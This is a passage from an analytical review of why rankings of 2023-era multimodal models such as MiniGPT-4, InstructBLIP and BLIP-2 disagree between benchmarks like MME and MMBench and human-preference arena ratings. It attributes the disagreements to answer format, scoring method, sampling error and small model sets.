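The claim by Xu and colleagues that success on existing datasets didn't carry over to open questions rests on the coefficient of −0.69. Even on its own, this is weak evidence, since unrelated rankings of eight models would produce a coefficient that extreme about 7% of the time. The negative correlation disappears with the second list. The idea that visitors simply preferred longer replies also fits the first list well but the second hardly at all.

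Sampling error could explain most of this, because six of the eight models in the first list are within 24 points of each other, which is less than the margin of error of a single rating. For VPGTrans, a different prompt might account for some of the move between seventh and third place, since it used a prompt in MiniGPT-4's form in the first list, according to a note there.

BLIP-2 is the one model whose ranking still reverses. It came last in both lists, about 50 points below the average, but second on LVLM-eHub's datasets and second of the seven on MME. Its short answers are a likely reason, but the people who rated the household plans also gave it the lowest marks for recognizing objects (2.03 out of 5) and for spatial relations (1.68). The datasets and the human judges probably measured different abilities in this case, since a model can be good at answering "What is written in the image?"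 and still write a poor plan for tidying a kitchen.

### Changing less at a time

An arena rating and an MME score differ in their questions, answer format, grader and aggregation method, so comparing them can't show which difference caused a disagreement. Several experiments varied fewer of these factors.

GVTBench's object tasks come closest to a control, because two laboratories got scores on them that differed by only about 2 points on average. Running a test in a different laboratory therefore need not change the rankings much if the protocol stays the same and the gaps between models' scores are large.

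The table below covers every model that both Liu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues tested on MMBench, except Kosmos-2, which both groups scored by likelihood. The seven models are InstructBLIP, LLaMA-Adapter, LLaVA, MiniGPT-4, mPLUG-Owl, Otter and Shikra.

| Comparison | What changed | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMBench asked once and with rotation | Only the rotation | 0.96 |
| MMBench and MME, both with likelihood scoring | The questions and the number of options | 0.61 |
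| MMBench with written answers and with likelihood scoring | The answering method, the laboratory and perhaps some versions | 0.18 |

Rotation lowered every score a good deal but changed the order of only one pair, InstructBLIP and LLaVA. The answering method changed the order almost completely. Across seven models, two different benchmarks with the same answering method agreed better (correlation 0.61) than one benchmark with two answering methods (0.18). That difference is well within chance for seven models, but it fits what ReForm-Eval found when it scored the same models with both answering methods. For all nine models in ChEF, the correlation between MMBench and MME was 0.80.

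The rankings may differ partly because ChEF put models that rarely answer with an option letter at a disadvantage. ChEF compared the probabilities of the option letters, whereas MMBench used answer extraction to make up for missing letters. In an early trial by Liu and colleagues, a script could find a letter in 91.2% of InstructBLIP's replies and 71.6% of MiniGPT-4's, but in only 42.6% of mPLUG-Owl's and 9.9% of LLaVA's. Compared with the single-pass scores in the MMBench paper, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 each scored about 4 points higher in ChEF, while mPLUG-Owl scored 18 points lower and LLaVA 13 points lower. Otter doesn't fit this explanation, because it always wrote a letter and still scored 15 points lower in ChEF, though the version tested may have been different.

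The way a benchmark combines results can separate two models that get nearly the same share of questions right. On MME's perception questions, mPLUG-Owl was right 72.0% of the time and InstructBLIP 72.8%, but their perception scores are 967 and 1,213. The scores differ this much because MME weights subtasks equally and counts accuracy+. mPLUG-Owl did well on landmarks, which have 200 images, and very badly on the object subtasks, which have 30 images each and where it seems to have answered yes to nearly everything.

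### MiniGPT-4: second, last, and 7.28

MiniGPT-4 ranked second in one arena list and fourth in the other, with ratings of 1021.3 and 1011.9. Both ratings are within the margin of error of the average, which is 1,000. Visitors therefore rated the model about average, and its last place on MME is less puzzling than a fall from second place would be.

Answer format partly explains MiniGPT-4's low rank on MME. The model answered 46% of all MME questions correctly and ranked 30th on perception, where random guessing would have ranked 27th. Using likelihood scoring, which prevents replies in the wrong form, Shi and colleagues measured its accuracy at 57.12%. That is better than guessing and better than three of the other eight models, but far below InstructBLIP's 72.0%.

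The MMBench results suggest that format is not the whole explanation. MiniGPT-4 came last of the six shared models, whether or not the answer options were rotated, even though MMBench extracts the chosen option from each model's reply. The 7B version seems to have been weak at choosing between fixed answers. It rose to fourth of nine on MMBench in ChEF's tests, but mainly because other models lost more points than it gained.

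It did better when people judged longer replies. In the household study, its plans had the third-highest average score of the eight models, and only mPLUG-Owl's were less concise. The raters may have rewarded some real ability to describe a scene or just fluent writing, and a study with fifteen raters and six scenes is too small to show which.

MiniGPT-4 scored 7.28 on LAMM's GPT metric, which covered question answering, classification and captioning, plus a little detection and counting. Yin and colleagues found nothing so extreme on the ordinary metrics for such tasks. MiniGPT-4 was second of the four models on CIFAR-10, ScienceQA, aerial photographs and captions, and it had the best score for recognizing smiles. It failed outright on diagrams, and also on counting because it rarely gave a specific number. These failures would lower a GPT grade, but hardly to a sixth of the next model's.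 The score makes more sense if GPT ranked the models against each other, as LAMM's appendix suggests. In that case, it is poor evidence of how bad MiniGPT-4's replies were.

### InstructBLIP: first, sixth, and first again

InstructBLIP ranked first on the datasets but sixth in the arena, which Xu and colleagues attribute to overfitting to question-answering data. Its MMBench results seem to support this explanation. Most of the MMBench questions were new, and InstructBLIP came fifth of the six shared models. Its 7B version scored only 38.3% on the test split of version 1.1.

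The ChEF results count against the idea that InstructBLIP learned only the questions in its training data. With likelihood scoring, it came first of nine models on MMBench, and also first on MME, ScienceQA and SEED-Bench. If it had learned only its training questions, the same unfamiliar questions should have been hard for it under either scoring method. Its training may have helped in another way, by teaching it to give short answers in the requested form, which would raise its score on a test based on the probabilities of letters or of "yes" and "no". The effect of training on similar data is then hard to separate from the effect of learning the answer format, because the same examples taught both.

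The format effect shows more directly in text reading. Across the 12 text-reading datasets in LVLM-eHub, InstructBLIP correctly read 75% of the words on average and LLaMA-Adapter V2 read 27%. The order reversed on MME's printed-text subtask, where LLaMA-Adapter V2 scored 102.5 points and InstructBLIP scored 72.5, below the 75 expected from random guessing. In the figures Fu and colleagues report, InstructBLIP got both questions right for 3 of the 20 images and exactly one right for the other 17. Random guessing would produce 17 or more such images only about once in 800 attempts. InstructBLIP must have given the same answer to both questions about each of those 17 images. Although it could often write down a word it saw, it did not use that ability to reject wrong words.

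InstructBLIP's two arena ratings, 1003.7 and 999.5, are almost exactly average, so they are weak evidence for or against overfitting.

### Larger comparisons

Later studies have correlated benchmarks over many more models. On a leaderboard of 4,576 text models, *BenchScope* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 between BBH and MMLU-Pro, two tests of reasoning and knowledge, with a 95% interval from 0.95 to 0.97. For the seven models in both the arena and MME, an approximate interval would be much wider, from about −0.9 to 0.6.

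A correlation depends on which models are compared as well as how many. In *BenchScope*, the correlation between the same two tests was 0.88 among models with at least 30 billion parameters. The agreement Zhang and colleagues found between MMBench's abilities was also weaker among strong models. If some models are bad at everything and others are fairly good at everything, any two tests will rank them in mostly the same order. The eight models of June 2023 were mostly of similar size and built from similar parts, so correlations between their rankings are likely to be low even if the tests are sound.

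Zhang and colleagues also give an example of benchmarks disagreeing because their content differs. They compared four mathematics benchmarks for multimodal models, using the results of 37 models, and found weaker correlations than one might expect from tests of the same subject. MathVista agreed least with the others. Between 30% and 40% of its questions were about things like charts and general scenes, and when the team removed the general questions, its agreement with the other benchmarks rose considerably. "Perception" is at least as loose a label as "mathematics". On MME it includes naming film posters and celebrities, which requires knowledge that GVTBench's counting questions don't. In MMBench, recognizing celebrities was the ability least related to the rest.

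Two tests of the same ability can still have a low correlation because of random error or differences in how each developer ran them. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) compares 12 benchmarks for models that have to reason about physical space. It predicts each benchmark's scores from the other 11, leaving out one model at a time, and finds that some benchmarks are largely predictable and others are not. MindCube was among the best predictors for seven of the other 11. But the scores come from model cards and papers, so developers may have used different prompts and marking rules, and each pair of benchmarks is compared on a different set of models. Some benchmarks may look unique only because developers ran them inconsistently.

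These studies still offer little evidence on human preference. *PerceptionRubrics* (2026), a benchmark that grades detailed descriptions of images, compared its scores with ratings from the Vision Arena leaderboard, which collects people's votes on replies about images. Both ranked five models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.6, in the same order. Two older captioning benchmarks, DOCCI and DetailCaps, matched the votes much less closely, and DOCCI gave nearly the same score to models that people rated very differently.

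Two rankings of five models would match perfectly by chance once in 120 attempts, so there is probably some real agreement. The correlation between the scores was 0.916, but the strength of the agreement is uncertain because, with only five models, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.99. The five also include models from different generations, which makes them easier to rank than the eight that visitors compared in June 2023. A more demanding test would use twenty or thirty models with similar ratings and adjust the votes for reply length.
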